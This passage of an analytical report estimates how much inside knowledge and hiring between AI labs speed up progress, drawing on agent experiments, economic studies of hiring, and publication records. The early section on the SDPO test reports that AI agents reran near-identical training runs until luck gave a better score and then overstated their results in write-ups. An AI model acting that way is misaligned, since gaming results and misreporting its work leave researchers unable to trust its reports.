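A later test used stronger agents and a harder task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave each agent 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips but no internet access, and told it to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

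OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after an adjustment for the extra training time its method needed. It seems to have got that far by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. A human team without inside knowledge can make a similar mistake and pursue a lucky result for weeks. A recruit who had seen the same idea fail in a larger trial could stop them.

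Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen SDPO in their training data and retained details of it. Astra got the highest score by reimplementing part of the method, though it still fell short of the original result. Because Astra is also newer than Sol, it might have beaten Sol even on a task whose answer was in neither model's training data, so the difference between their scores does not measure the value of knowing about SDPO. Comparing a star recruit with the hiring lab's existing staff raises the same problem, since the recruit may differ from them in ability as well as knowledge.

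Fable 5.1 also had information about SDPO but benefited little from it. It tried to implement the method, got several bad results and gave up. Someone who had watched SDPO succeed would have had more reason to suspect a bug and keep going. First-hand experience may therefore be worth more than a written account, even one with every technical detail.

Giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper allowed a cleaner comparison, because it changed what the model knew but not its general ability. The model still didn't match the paper's result. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks for agents. The speedrunning results also support this conclusion, but the SDPO test covers only one method, and another might have given a different result.

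### From agents to human recruits

A secret could be worth much more or much less to an agent than to a lab that hires a person who knows it. A recruit can answer questions, recognize a training run that is going wrong and warn colleagues about approaches that failed. The agents got a fixed text, and none of the speedrunning hints were about failures.

Inside knowledge also becomes harder to replace as experiments get larger. In the speedrun, a lab could test 100 three-minute ideas in five hours on a single machine, but it could not test that many with training runs that take months and occupy most of its computers. Small trials help only partly, because some methods that work in small models stop working in large ones. A recruit who has seen the large runs therefore knows something that the hiring lab would need a lot of time and computing to find out.

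Other differences reduce the value of a recruit's knowledge. Each agent worked alone, while a frontier lab has hundreds of researchers, some of whom may already know the method or be close to finding it. A recruit also has to persuade colleagues to use the method, and may have legal reasons not to share it.

A randomized experiment on people could settle part of this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used one to measure the value of a better AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or further training, a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

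A lab could use the same design to measure the value of a secret. Before briefing newly hired engineers on its methods, it could randomly divide them into three groups. The first would receive an account of an unpublished method that works, the second a list of failed approaches, and the third neither. The groups would have similar ability on average, so differences in the time they took would come from the information. The lab could also see how much of the benefit came from knowing the failures.

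The result would still not directly show how many months a whole lab would save, because a secret affects only part of the work. Suppose it makes one fifth of a project 1.8 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes 0.8 + 0.2/1.8, or about 0.91, of its original time, so a ten-month project would finish less than a month early.

### An estimate of two and a half months

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who drafted the Redwood Research essay on inside information, estimated the value of what lab employees know. He judged that a job at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information its staff normally see, would be as useful to him for learning things "helpful for making AI go well" as seeing everything he would know about 2.5 months in the future.

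He writes that the median view among the AI company staff he asked was similar. But he does not say how many he asked, how he chose them or exactly what he asked, and he says he would like someone to do a proper survey. Many of his contacts work on AI safety, so they may share his view of which information is important.

That view has a large effect on the estimate. Buck ranks information about safety work highest, because outsiders know little about how companies train their models' character and behavior. Knowledge of what unreleased models can do comes second. He ranks algorithms and architecture lowest, partly because he doubts that companies have much "secret sauce". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones, even though their makers have less computing power and worse data. He also thinks he would learn little about safety from most algorithmic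 secrets. In his view, no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, matters for understanding how to align AI with human intentions.

A competitor would probably rank these kinds of information differently. For example, a trick that halves the cost of training might be worth almost nothing in Buck's thought experiment but a great deal to a rival lab. His evidence that such tricks are scarce is also weaker than it appears. He acknowledges in a footnote that developers of open-weight models probably trained them partly on the outputs of stronger models, so their methods may be further behind than their capabilities suggest.

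The estimate could also be too high for a rival lab. Much of what Buck would learn about safety training wouldn't make the next model arrive sooner. He also compares an employee with himself, a well-connected outsider. A rival lab may know more than he does, since some AI companies are good at tracking rumors about their competitors. He guesses that a technical employee closes more than half, but not all, of the information gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive.

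With efficiency growing sixfold a year, 2.5 months of progress in methods is worth, at face value, 6^(2.5/12), or about 1.45 times the computation. The multiple would be 1.26 with threefold growth and 2.35 with sixtyfold growth. These figures treat Buck's information as if it were all about methods for building more capable models, so they illustrate the scale rather than estimate what a recruit brings.

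Early knowledge also doesn't necessarily accelerate a lab's work. A lab that learns something 2.5 months early may be in the middle of a training run it can't change, or may lack the computers to act on the information. And if Buck is right about the typical lead, a recruit who takes three months off between jobs will arrive knowing little that is still secret, but with the same skill and experience.

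Secrets also vary widely in value, which a typical figure doesn't show. Buck lists a few past algorithmic secrets that did matter for safety. One was OpenAI's work on reasoning, which the company kept quiet for about ten months before announcing o1. Another was the discovery that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains in capability. He thinks OpenAI staff knew this well before others did. Knowing what doesn't work is valuable too, and this discovery could have kept a rival from investing too much in that approach. At sixfold a year, a full ten-month lead is equivalent to about 4.5 times the computation. A researcher who left OpenAI at the start of those ten months could have taken far more valuable knowledge to a rival than one who left in a quieter period.

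Buck suspects that labs now have fewer secrets of that importance. He expects insiders' advantage to shrink for a while, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. He thinks it may then grow if one company pulls far enough ahead to hold its models back.

### Aschenbrenner's claim about larger clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much larger claim in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He predicted that within a few years, algorithmic secrets would matter more than having a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He was mainly concerned that China would obtain these secrets. He warned that it could do so through espionage, or that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone who knew them.

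Aschenbrenner assumed that methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years of progress, and a hundredfold advantage takes four. His prediction therefore required the leading labs to keep their methods secret for years, and he expected American labs to be years ahead if they protected their secrets. If methods have instead improved sixfold a year, a lead of about 15 months would be enough for a tenfold advantage.

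The best-known secret of the period lasted only about a year. OpenAI's reasoning work existed by November 2023, and DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model a year later. At the ordinary rate of progress, a year's lead is worth a factor of six. But reasoning was an unusual advance, and Epoch AI mentions it as a possible exception to the rule that a single innovation can't make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. Aschenbrenner's lower figure may have been about right for this one secret while it lasted.

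He also expected labs to reach a "data wall", beyond which more computing power alone would not produce better models. They would then need new methods, such as reinforcement learning, and a rival without those methods would be unable to improve its models. Reinforcement learning did become central to the next generation of models, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek already had its own method and didn't need a defector from OpenAI to provide one.

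Aschenbrenner also assumed that secrets are easy to pass on. Employees of trading firms had told him that an hour of conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thought many key AI secrets could pass just as quickly. The Chinchilla rule could, but the agents' failures with written hints suggest that some secrets need more than a description, although a team of human experts would probably do better than the agents did. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, while a larger number know the basic idea. Most recruits would therefore bring only the idea. His figures of 10 and 100 also cover everything the leading labs would discover over several years, and any one person would know only a fraction of that.

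Finally, Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall far behind because the leading labs had stopped publishing. His prediction depended on the labs keeping their secrets, which he believed they were constantly leaking. By Epoch AI's measure, open models have stayed behind by a roughly constant amount. Buck treats the small gap as a sign that the labs have few important secrets, but labs would also stay close together if their secrets were valuable and spread quickly. In that case, hiring could be part of what keeps them close, even though stopping any one hire would make little difference because the same knowledge would soon arrive some other way.

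A lab that doesn't exchange gossip or staff with its rivals would help distinguish these possibilities. If secrets are valuable and spread mainly through people, such a lab should fall behind. DeepSeek is the closest example. Its quick progress in reasoning is only moderate evidence that know-how carried by people isn't essential, because DeepSeek could also learn from public research and perhaps from its rivals' models.

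### The limits of copying

In its essay on labs with little computing power, Epoch AI is much more skeptical than Aschenbrenner about what copied methods can achieve. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that the poorer labs could make up such a gap by copying.

One reason is the time it takes to train a model. Even if a poorer lab learned all of a rival's methods on the day the rival released a model, it might need three months to train its own, and the rival would keep advancing meanwhile. This objection holds for methods learned at release, but a recruit can bring them earlier. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck. Someone who left at that point could have brought the methods to a new employer early enough for it to finish a three-month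 training run before GPT-4 was public, if it had enough computers. Labs have since shortened the gap between training and release.

The essay also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on computing for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need to experiment. But copying could still have sped up their progress without reducing that spending. A lab that learns from a recruit that six of its ten ideas will fail can test six others instead.

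Epoch AI adds that rich labs can also copy poorer ones, by reading their publications and hiring their researchers, which limits how much copying can change the labs' ranking.

Copying could also help a lab substantially without closing a tenfold gap. If it tripled the lab's effective computation, that would equal about seven months of progress at sixfold growth a year, but the lab would still have less than a third of its rival's effective computation. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore compatible with Buck's figure of 2.5 months, and with an effect nearly three times as large.

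To show how much companies generally learn from one another, Epoch AI cites economic research on firms outside AI. In that research, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with a gap in computing power. The figure also combines every way knowledge spreads between firms, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from hiring.

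## Statistical studies of firms that hire from other firms

Economists have also studied hiring separately from other ways knowledge spreads, mostly in industries with thousands of firms and good public records. They can't observe what a firm would have done without a hire either, so they usually compare the firm, patent or scientist affected by a move with one that closely resembles it but wasn't affected. How well this would work for AI labs depends on whether such a match exists and on what the study measures.

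### Following a recruit's patents

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, used these citations to test whether firms use an inventor's earlier work more after hiring that inventor. They started with patents that inventors had applied for between 1981 and 1990, before moving to another firm. They paired each with a control patent in the same technology class and from the same year. The control came from a different firm, and its inventor did not change employers in the next 12 years. For the resulting 3,976 pairs, they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move.

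An invented example shows why they needed the controls. Suppose a firm hires an inventor who has ten patents. Before the move it cites them twice a year in total, and afterwards nine times. It cites ten control patents once a year before the move and three times afterwards. Citations of the recruit's patents rose by seven, but the firm was becoming more interested in the whole technology, as the controls show. After the move it cited the recruit's patents six more times than the controls, but it already preferred them beforehand, which may be why it hired their inventor. Difference-in-differences corrects for both problems by subtracting one change from the other:

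(9 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 5

The method assumes that without the hire, citations of the recruit's patents would have risen from two to four, the same increase of two as the controls. Citations actually rose to nine, so the estimated effect of the hire is five citations, a 250% rise on the original two.

That assumption can greatly change the estimate. The control patents' citations tripled, and if the recruit's had also tripled, they would have reached six, leaving an effect of only three. The data can't show which assumption is right, but both give the same answer if the two groups start at the same level, which is one reason to match the groups closely.

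The table gives the actual averages, in citations per patent per year by the hiring firm.

| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The difference between the changes is 0.0246. After adjusting for each patent's age, the calendar year and fixed differences between patents, Singh and Agrawal estimated an effect of 0.0283, a 202% rise on the recruits' original rate. The figure in the version published in 2011 is about 219%. Comparing the two groups only after the move would have given 484%.

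Citations of the recruits' patents had already begun to rise slightly in the two years before the move, so the firms may have been turning toward those inventors' fields anyway. Singh and Agrawal therefore built a stricter sample of 2,543 pairs, also matched on earlier citations and the inventor's experience. The early rise disappeared, and the estimate barely changed, at 0.0296. This is good evidence that the increase came with the hire. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out a firm starting to use an inventor's ideas for some other reason just as it hires the inventor. A new project, for example, could easily lead a firm to do both.

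The percentage also makes the effect sound larger than it is. A recruit with ten patents would bring roughly one extra citation every three and a half years.

Almost half of the increase in firms' citations of their recruits' earlier patents came from the recruits themselves, with 54% remaining once those citations were excluded. When Singh and Agrawal also excluded citations by people who had shared a patent with the recruit, 32% remained. Recruits' share of the firm's citations of their earlier patents fell very slowly, staying above a third for at least eight years after the move. A firm that hires an inventor mostly gets the inventor's own continued work, which it could lose if the inventor leaves again.

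The pattern may differ at an AI lab, where hundreds of people contribute to the same model. If a recruit adds a better method to the shared training program, every colleague's work benefits, even if none of them understands the method. But a recruit who mostly continues an old project would have little effect outside that project.

### Why more use of an idea doesn't mean faster progress

A firm can use a recruit's ideas more without reaching any result sooner. It may have dropped an equally good approach of its own to use the recruit's, or it may have been a month from finding the same idea. A recruit could also save a lab three months of failed training runs by remembering a single setting, without that ever appearing in a citation. Calculating acceleration requires the date the firm reached a result and the date it would have reached it without the recruit, and citation counts include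 neither.

Repeating the study on AI labs would also be difficult. The labs hold few patents on their most important methods, so a researcher would have to use papers and code instead. More importantly, patents are public, so the hiring firms could have read about every invention in Singh and Agrawal's sample without hiring anyone. Citations still rose considerably, which suggests that employing the inventor gives a firm something beyond what the patent contains. But outsiders can't count how often a lab uses an unpublished method before and after a hire, or find a comparable unpublished method to serve as a control.

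The dates of the moves are also imprecise. Singh and Agrawal inferred each move from an inventor's last patent at one firm and first patent at the next, which could be up to four years apart. This method is precise enough for a study that follows a patent for 12 years, but not for detecting an acceleration of a few months.

Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016), in *Learning by Hiring*, point out another weakness of this approach: it misses anyone who doesn't patent both before and after moving. They instead tracked every arrival and departure at 94 chemical engineering departments in American universities and measured how the research output of the existing staff responded. The benefits were larger for people who had joined recently and in departments whose members often worked together, and smaller in departments with more varied expertise.

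Separating a recruit's own output from everyone else's is closer to what an AI company would want to know. A similar study of AI labs would need their complete staff lists, because public records of papers or patents would miss researchers who stop publishing when they start confidential work. But even a complete record wouldn't show why the existing staff improved. Slavova and colleagues suggest that they learn from newcomers, but also compare themselves with them and work harder. An impressive recruit could speed up a whole lab this way without sharing any knowledge.

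### Studies of AI workers

Two recent studies focus on AI workers, using job histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online professional profiles. Both cover thousands of ordinary firms, including banks, retailers and manufacturers.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, started from about 535 million employment records and mapped the movement of AI workers between listed firms from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by looking for 213 terms in job titles and descriptions. To measure how central each firm was, they used PageRank, the method Google originally developed to rank web pages. A firm's score depends on the scores of the firms its recruits come from:

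score of firm i = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ (score of firm j × share of j's departing AI workers who join i)

Here N is the number of firms, and the sum covers every firm j that loses AI workers. A firm therefore scores highly if it attracts a large share of the people leaving other high-scoring firms. The formula does not account for who those people are or what they know.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts a firm's enterprise value, which is roughly the market value of its shares plus its debts, minus its cash. Across 20,413 firm-years (one firm observed in one year), a rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 2.3% higher enterprise value the next year, or about $230 million for a company worth $10 billion. They compared different years of the same firm and controlled for its assets, cash and numbers of AI and other workers.

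The link to earnings was weaker, and the link to enterprise value shrank when the researchers controlled for the firm's earlier value. In the same equation, firms with more AI workers had slightly lower values when the other variables were held constant. This more likely reflects overlap among the measures than AI workers destroying value, which is a reason to be cautious about reading such figures as effects.

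The study's second design is better suited to testing the effect of hiring. Li and colleagues looked for firms whose rank in the network jumped by an amount in the top tenth of all such changes between 2013 and 2019. They compared each with a firm in the same region and industry that never had such a jump and had a similar rank in each of the previous three years. Among the firms that met these criteria, they chose the most similar in rank, AI employment, assets and enterprise value, including recent changes in employment and value. They measured similarity with the Mahalanobis distance, which puts characteristics on a common scale and avoids double-counting those that tend to go together.

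Of 246 eligible jumps, 139 had an acceptable match. The values of the firms that jumped and their matches moved similarly before the jump. Afterwards, the firms that jumped were worth about 10% more on average, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 21%. The gap grew from about 1.5% in the year of the jump to about 26% five years later.

The paper's first analysis implies that the improvement in network position should have raised firm value by only 1 or 2%, but the actual gap from the first year onward was 11 to 26%. These figures suggest that attracting the right AI workers does not by itself make a firm 10% more valuable. Li and colleagues conclude that the jumps were part of a broader expansion. The firms also increased their AI staff and revenue, and research spending rose by about 15% among those that reported it. The same confounder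 made Meta's 2025 hiring hard to interpret. Matching on the years before an event can't remove it, because a new strategy can begin in the same year as the hiring.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, focused on where the recruits came from. They used about 460 million job records and followed 3,502 listed American firms from 2010 to 2023. For each firm, they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of staff working on AI at the firms it had hired AI workers from, weighted by the number hired from each. If a firm hires three AI workers from a company where 2% of staff work on AI and one from a company where 10% do, its AI pool is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%.

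They then estimated how sales depend on this figure, controlling for the firm's spending on equipment and materials and its number of employees. Both sales and this figure are in logarithms, so the coefficient of 0.005 means that a firm that doubled its AI pool would have sales about 0.35% higher (2^0.005 ≈ 1.0035). The coefficient fell to 0.002 after they accounted for recruits in other kinds of information technology. They still consider the effect large, given that AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce.

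Wang and colleagues compared firms within the same industry rather than tracking each firm over time, because most firms' hiring sources changed little from year to year. This comparison could be misleading, since well-run firms may both sell more and attract people from AI-intensive companies. To address this, they used an instrument, which is something that affects whom a firm hires but shouldn't affect its sales in any other way. Their instrument was how strictly the states a firm recruited from enforce non-compete agreements, which temporarily stop employees from joining a competitor. With this instrument, the estimate was 0.007.

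The instrument is only partly convincing, because it uses each firm's own mix of recruits. A firm that hires mainly in California, which bans these agreements, gets a different score from one that hires mainly in Texas, and the two firms may differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues found much the same results after leaving out firms based in California, but their sample still included firms elsewhere that recruit there. The instrument would be of little use for studying the leading American AI labs, because most of them are in California and hire from one another under the same rules.

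The paper also reports that the right recruits speed up innovation, but its measure of speed depends only on the quantity of output. It calculates the time an innovation takes as 365 days divided by the number of patents or trademarks in a year. A firm with 10 patents a year has an innovation time of 36.5 days, and one with 20 has 18.25 days. If a firm doubles its research staff and gets twice as many patents, its innovation time halves, even if every project takes as long as before.

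Its finding about which source firms are most valuable has a similar problem. The benefits seemed to come mainly from recruits whose previous employers had flat hierarchies. But the paper measures flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of seniority levels, and it counts at most 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees will therefore nearly always count as flatter than one with 1,000, so the benefit may come from hiring people from large companies.

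Neither study measures what any firm's AI systems can do. A share price can rise because investors are impressed by a famous recruit, and sales can rise because of better marketing. A lab can also make a major advance years before earning anything from it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that financial outcomes don't directly capture the transfer of knowledge. The studies could not include OpenAI or Anthropic among the firms whose value or sales they measured, because both companies were private throughout the study periods.

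One could keep these designs but replace enterprise value with a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The job records already exist, but the small number of labs is an obstacle. Even with thousands of firms to choose from, Li and colleagues left more than 40% of the eligible jumps unmatched, including every one in Southeast Asia.

### Deaths and other accidents of timing

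The main weakness of all these studies is that firms choose whom to hire and when. A few researchers have avoided this problem by studying events that nobody chose. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined what happened to the coauthors of eminent life scientists who died suddenly. Unlike a resignation, which is often related to how well a coauthor's research was going, an unexpected death is unlikely to be.

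"Superstar Extinction" (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measures how an eminent scientist's death affects the output of coauthors. Of 10,349 elite scientists, 248 had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. The study excludes 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining 112 had, in total, more than 5,000 coauthors at American medical schools. The study matches nearly all of these coauthors to similar scientists who had the same pattern of publications up to the death but whose own eminent collaborators had not died. After the death, the coauthors' output, weighted to give more credit for papers in more-cited journals, fell by 5 to 8% relative to the matched scientists and had not recovered by the end of the study.

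The details suggest that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Their output fell even when papers written with the star were excluded, and it fell most for those who worked on similar topics. The researchers found no sign that coauthors suffered more when the star had good connections to the committees that award grants, which suggests that the star had not mainly provided influence. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) used 63 later deaths and found a similar result for research quality, which declined significantly only among coauthors whose expertise was close to the star's. The number of papers, however, also fell among those whose expertise was very different.

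If AI research works the same way, a recruit's effect should appear first in the team working on the same problems, and evaluators could miss it if they look only at a lab's overall scores.

The loss took three to four years to become statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues suggest this is because coauthors first used up the star's last ideas and because grants typically run three to five years. AI labs work much faster, but a similar lag is possible. A source lab that loses an important researcher may keep releasing good models for a while because the researcher had already helped plan them. An observer who checks too soon would conclude that the departure did no harm.

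A death also differs from a job move because no other employer gains the researcher. In AI, a study of deaths would therefore measure the loss to the researcher's former lab, not the gain to a hiring lab.

A star's presence can even hold others back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined how the deaths of 452 stars affected their subfields. Collaborators published less in the star's subfield afterwards, but outsiders published markedly more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. A famous recruit might similarly discourage colleagues from pursuing a rival approach, and so could accelerate the new employer less than the recruit's own achievements suggest, or even slow it down. This is only an analogy, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against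 applying their results to fields dominated by a handful of large teams, such as particle physics, a description that also fits frontier AI.

The leading AI labs are too small and too young to have had enough sudden deaths to study, but an evaluator could study delays in new hires' start dates instead. Suppose a lab hires 40 researchers from its rivals, and random delays in visa processing keep 20 of them from starting for six months. Both groups would have similar skills on average, but many of the secrets the delayed group knew from their old employers would have lost their value by the time they started. If the delayed researchers were as useful in their first months at work as the others had been in theirs, secrets probably contributed little.

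This would separate skill from carried know-how, which none of the studies above can do, but the delays would have to be accidental. Contracts that make departing researchers wait before joining a competitor would be a poor substitute because the lab they are leaving has most reason to enforce them against the people who know its most valuable secrets. Visa delays mainly affect foreign researchers, and the most famous can often get an extraordinary-ability visa faster. The hiring lab would also need a consistent way to measure each recruit's contribution, such as how long a team takes to reach a set goal.

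### Too few labs

Luck in individual cases averages out in a study of thousands of firms, but not in a comparison of a few AI labs. Suppose one of seven comparable labs hires a star and then improves more than the rest. If the hire had no effect and each lab was equally likely to improve the most, the chance of this result would still be one in seven, or 14%. Researchers usually want a chance of at most 5%, which would take at least 20 labs.

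Studying several hires helps, but perhaps not enough. Let s be the typical random variation, in months, in how much earlier or later a lab reaches a capability than its comparison labs would suggest. Let d be the true acceleration. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% standard, a study needs about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

independent hires. Nobody has measured s for AI labs. If it were three months, a study would need about 12 hires to detect an acceleration of 2.5 months, and about 71 to detect one month. The labs have made more than 71 senior hires from one another, but few of these were independent. When a lab recruits ten people in the same summer, they count as one event, and the study can estimate only their combined effect, along with that of any computers the lab bought that summer.

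A control lab's earlier hires can also bias the estimate. Azoulay and colleagues warned that scientists whose star collaborator had already died make poor controls if the effect of the death is still growing. Similarly, if a lab made important hires two years ago and they are still speeding it up, using that lab as a control subtracts their effect from the new hire's effect and makes the estimate too low. Si and Wang checked their results with newer statistical methods that avoid this problem. But those methods need comparison cases that the event has not yet affected, and every leading AI lab may already have hired from its rivals.

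### When the controls are affected too

Difference-in-differences assumes that the event doesn't affect the controls. When it does, statisticians call this interference. Azoulay and colleagues worried about interference even in a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers, because coauthors of the elite scientists they studied made up 65% of the profession. They checked whether their results changed when they left out affected scientists and controls who were only a few coauthorships apart. This check isn't possible for AI labs, because almost all of them are directly connected.

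The method estimates the effect of a hire on the hiring lab minus its effect on the control lab. Even if the hire really speeds the hiring lab up by four months, the estimate depends on which lab is used as the control.

| Lab used as the control | Effect on the control | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| One with no connection to the hire | None | 4 months |
| The source lab, which lost a leader | Slowed by 1 month | 5 months |
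| One that learned some of the same methods through its own recruits | Sped up by 3 months | 1 month |
| One that learned everything the hiring lab did | Sped up by 4 months | 0 months |

In the last row, an observer would conclude that hiring has no effect, although it has sped up both labs by four months. This error becomes more likely as researchers move more freely between labs, so the method is least able to detect the effect of hiring when hiring might be speeding up the whole field.

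A lab that neither hires researchers from the others nor loses researchers to them would be a better control. DeepSeek comes closest, but it has much less computing power than the leading American labs and isn't fully isolated from them. Averaging several labs to match the hiring lab's past progress would give a closer comparison, but it wouldn't help if the hire affected all of those labs. Studying the dates of a single lab's releases avoids the need for a control lab, but requires assuming that the lab's earlier trend would have continued without the hire.

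Another possibility is to compare different capabilities within the same lab. Suppose a lab hires a speech researcher, and over the next year its speech score rises by 10 points and its mathematics score by 6. At other labs, speech rises by 5 points and mathematics by 4. The estimate is

(10 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 3 points

This calculation removes the effect of anything that improved all of the hiring lab's abilities equally, such as a new cluster of computers, and of anything that made speech easier for every lab. It doesn't remove interference, because other labs may have hired speech researchers too. The lab may also have moved computers from mathematics to speech when the recruit arrived, which would exaggerate the recruit's effect. The calculation works only for specialists. If a recruit knows how to keep very large training runs from failing, all of the lab's scores may rise together, and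 the calculation will give an effect close to zero.

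## Papers, credits and code as traces of transferred methods

To check whether a recruit brought a particular method, an outsider can look for it in public documents from the source lab and the hiring lab. Capability scores can't be used to identify the method, because many methods could raise the same score. If only the source lab had the method before the researcher left, and the hiring lab uses it soon after the researcher arrives, the researcher may well have brought it. However, the same documents also record methods that spread without anyone changing jobs.

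### Papers, citations and dates

Papers list their authors' employers, so they show roughly when a researcher moved and whether the researcher kept working on the same subject. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, trace Chris Olah's career from Google Brain, a former Google AI research group, to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, which he co-founded. He studied the inner workings of neural networks at all three. This continuity shows that a lab gained the researcher's own later work, but it doesn't show that colleagues learned anything. The patent studies had the same problem, since recruits themselves made almost half of the extra citations to their earlier inventions. Better evidence would be papers by colleagues who had never worked on the subject and who wrote without the recruit.

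Citations show which public documents a lab used. Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, in 2024 as a blog post and a code repository. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the report on a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, cites the post. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American developer, cites both the post and the repository. Jordan later joined OpenAI, but if OpenAI uses Muon, it could have learned the method from these public documents without hiring him. A lab has no document to cite when a recruit brings an unpublished method or when the lab invents the method itself, so a missing citation doesn't show which happened.

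The date of a preprint, a paper posted before formal review, shows only that its authors had the idea by then, though people often use it to decide who had the idea first. Suppose lab A has an idea in January and holds the paper back for six months, while lab B has it in March and posts it after two. B's paper comes out in May and A's in July, so B seems to have been two months ahead when it was two months behind. If B had got the idea by hiring someone from A in February, the dates would hide the transfer.

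### What the leading labs no longer publish

Delays of that length are realistic. OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). By February 2024, top AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher from the Financial Times report: "I cannot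 imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

Counts of papers suggest a similar change, though less clearly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds that industry-funded work grew from less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and that its share has since fallen by 14%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021. A falling share could mean only that universities are publishing more, but the conference study suggests that the material company researchers do publish may no longer offer a competitive edge.

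The publication record is even thinner for private AI companies. The Chinese news article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team. For all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of more than $1 billion, they counted the papers and preprints on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more. Many of those employees are not researchers, and the study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies announce much of their work. Even so, an outsider would have very little material for comparing what OpenAI's recruits wrote before and after they joined.

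The labs are most likely to keep secret the methods that rivals most want, which are also the most useful ones for a recruit to bring. Suppose a lab has 100 secret methods, 20 of them valuable. If it eventually publishes half of the minor ones but only a tenth of the valuable ones, outsiders will see 40 minor methods and 2 valuable ones. Valuable methods will then make up about 5% of those outsiders can trace, instead of 20%. A study that traced only published methods would therefore underestimate the importance of the know-how that recruits bring.

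Publication rules meant to keep methods from competitors may also lead some of the people who know those methods to join the competitors. Fortune reports figures from Zeki, which tracks AI talent, on the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the course of a year. Anthropic hired a quarter of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded staff.

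### What contributor lists show

Many labs still name the people who worked on a model. The Kimi K2 report lists 168 people alphabetically, without roles, and marks with asterisks the ten who had left the team. An outsider can use such a list to confirm that a recruit worked on the model, and can compare it with the previous model's list to estimate roughly when the recruit arrived. But the list doesn't distinguish someone who designed the model from someone who joined in the last month to fix a data pipeline. For example, only Shaowei Liu's own blog post shows that Liu worked on infrastructure, the systems that run the model.

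Some credit lists are more informative because they give people's roles. OpenAI's list for GPT-4o does, so Fletcher and Khan can report that Barret Zoph led its post-training and Sam Schoenholz led its optimization. A researcher's role at their former lab is often more useful evidence than their role at the new one, because it indicates which secrets they could have known.

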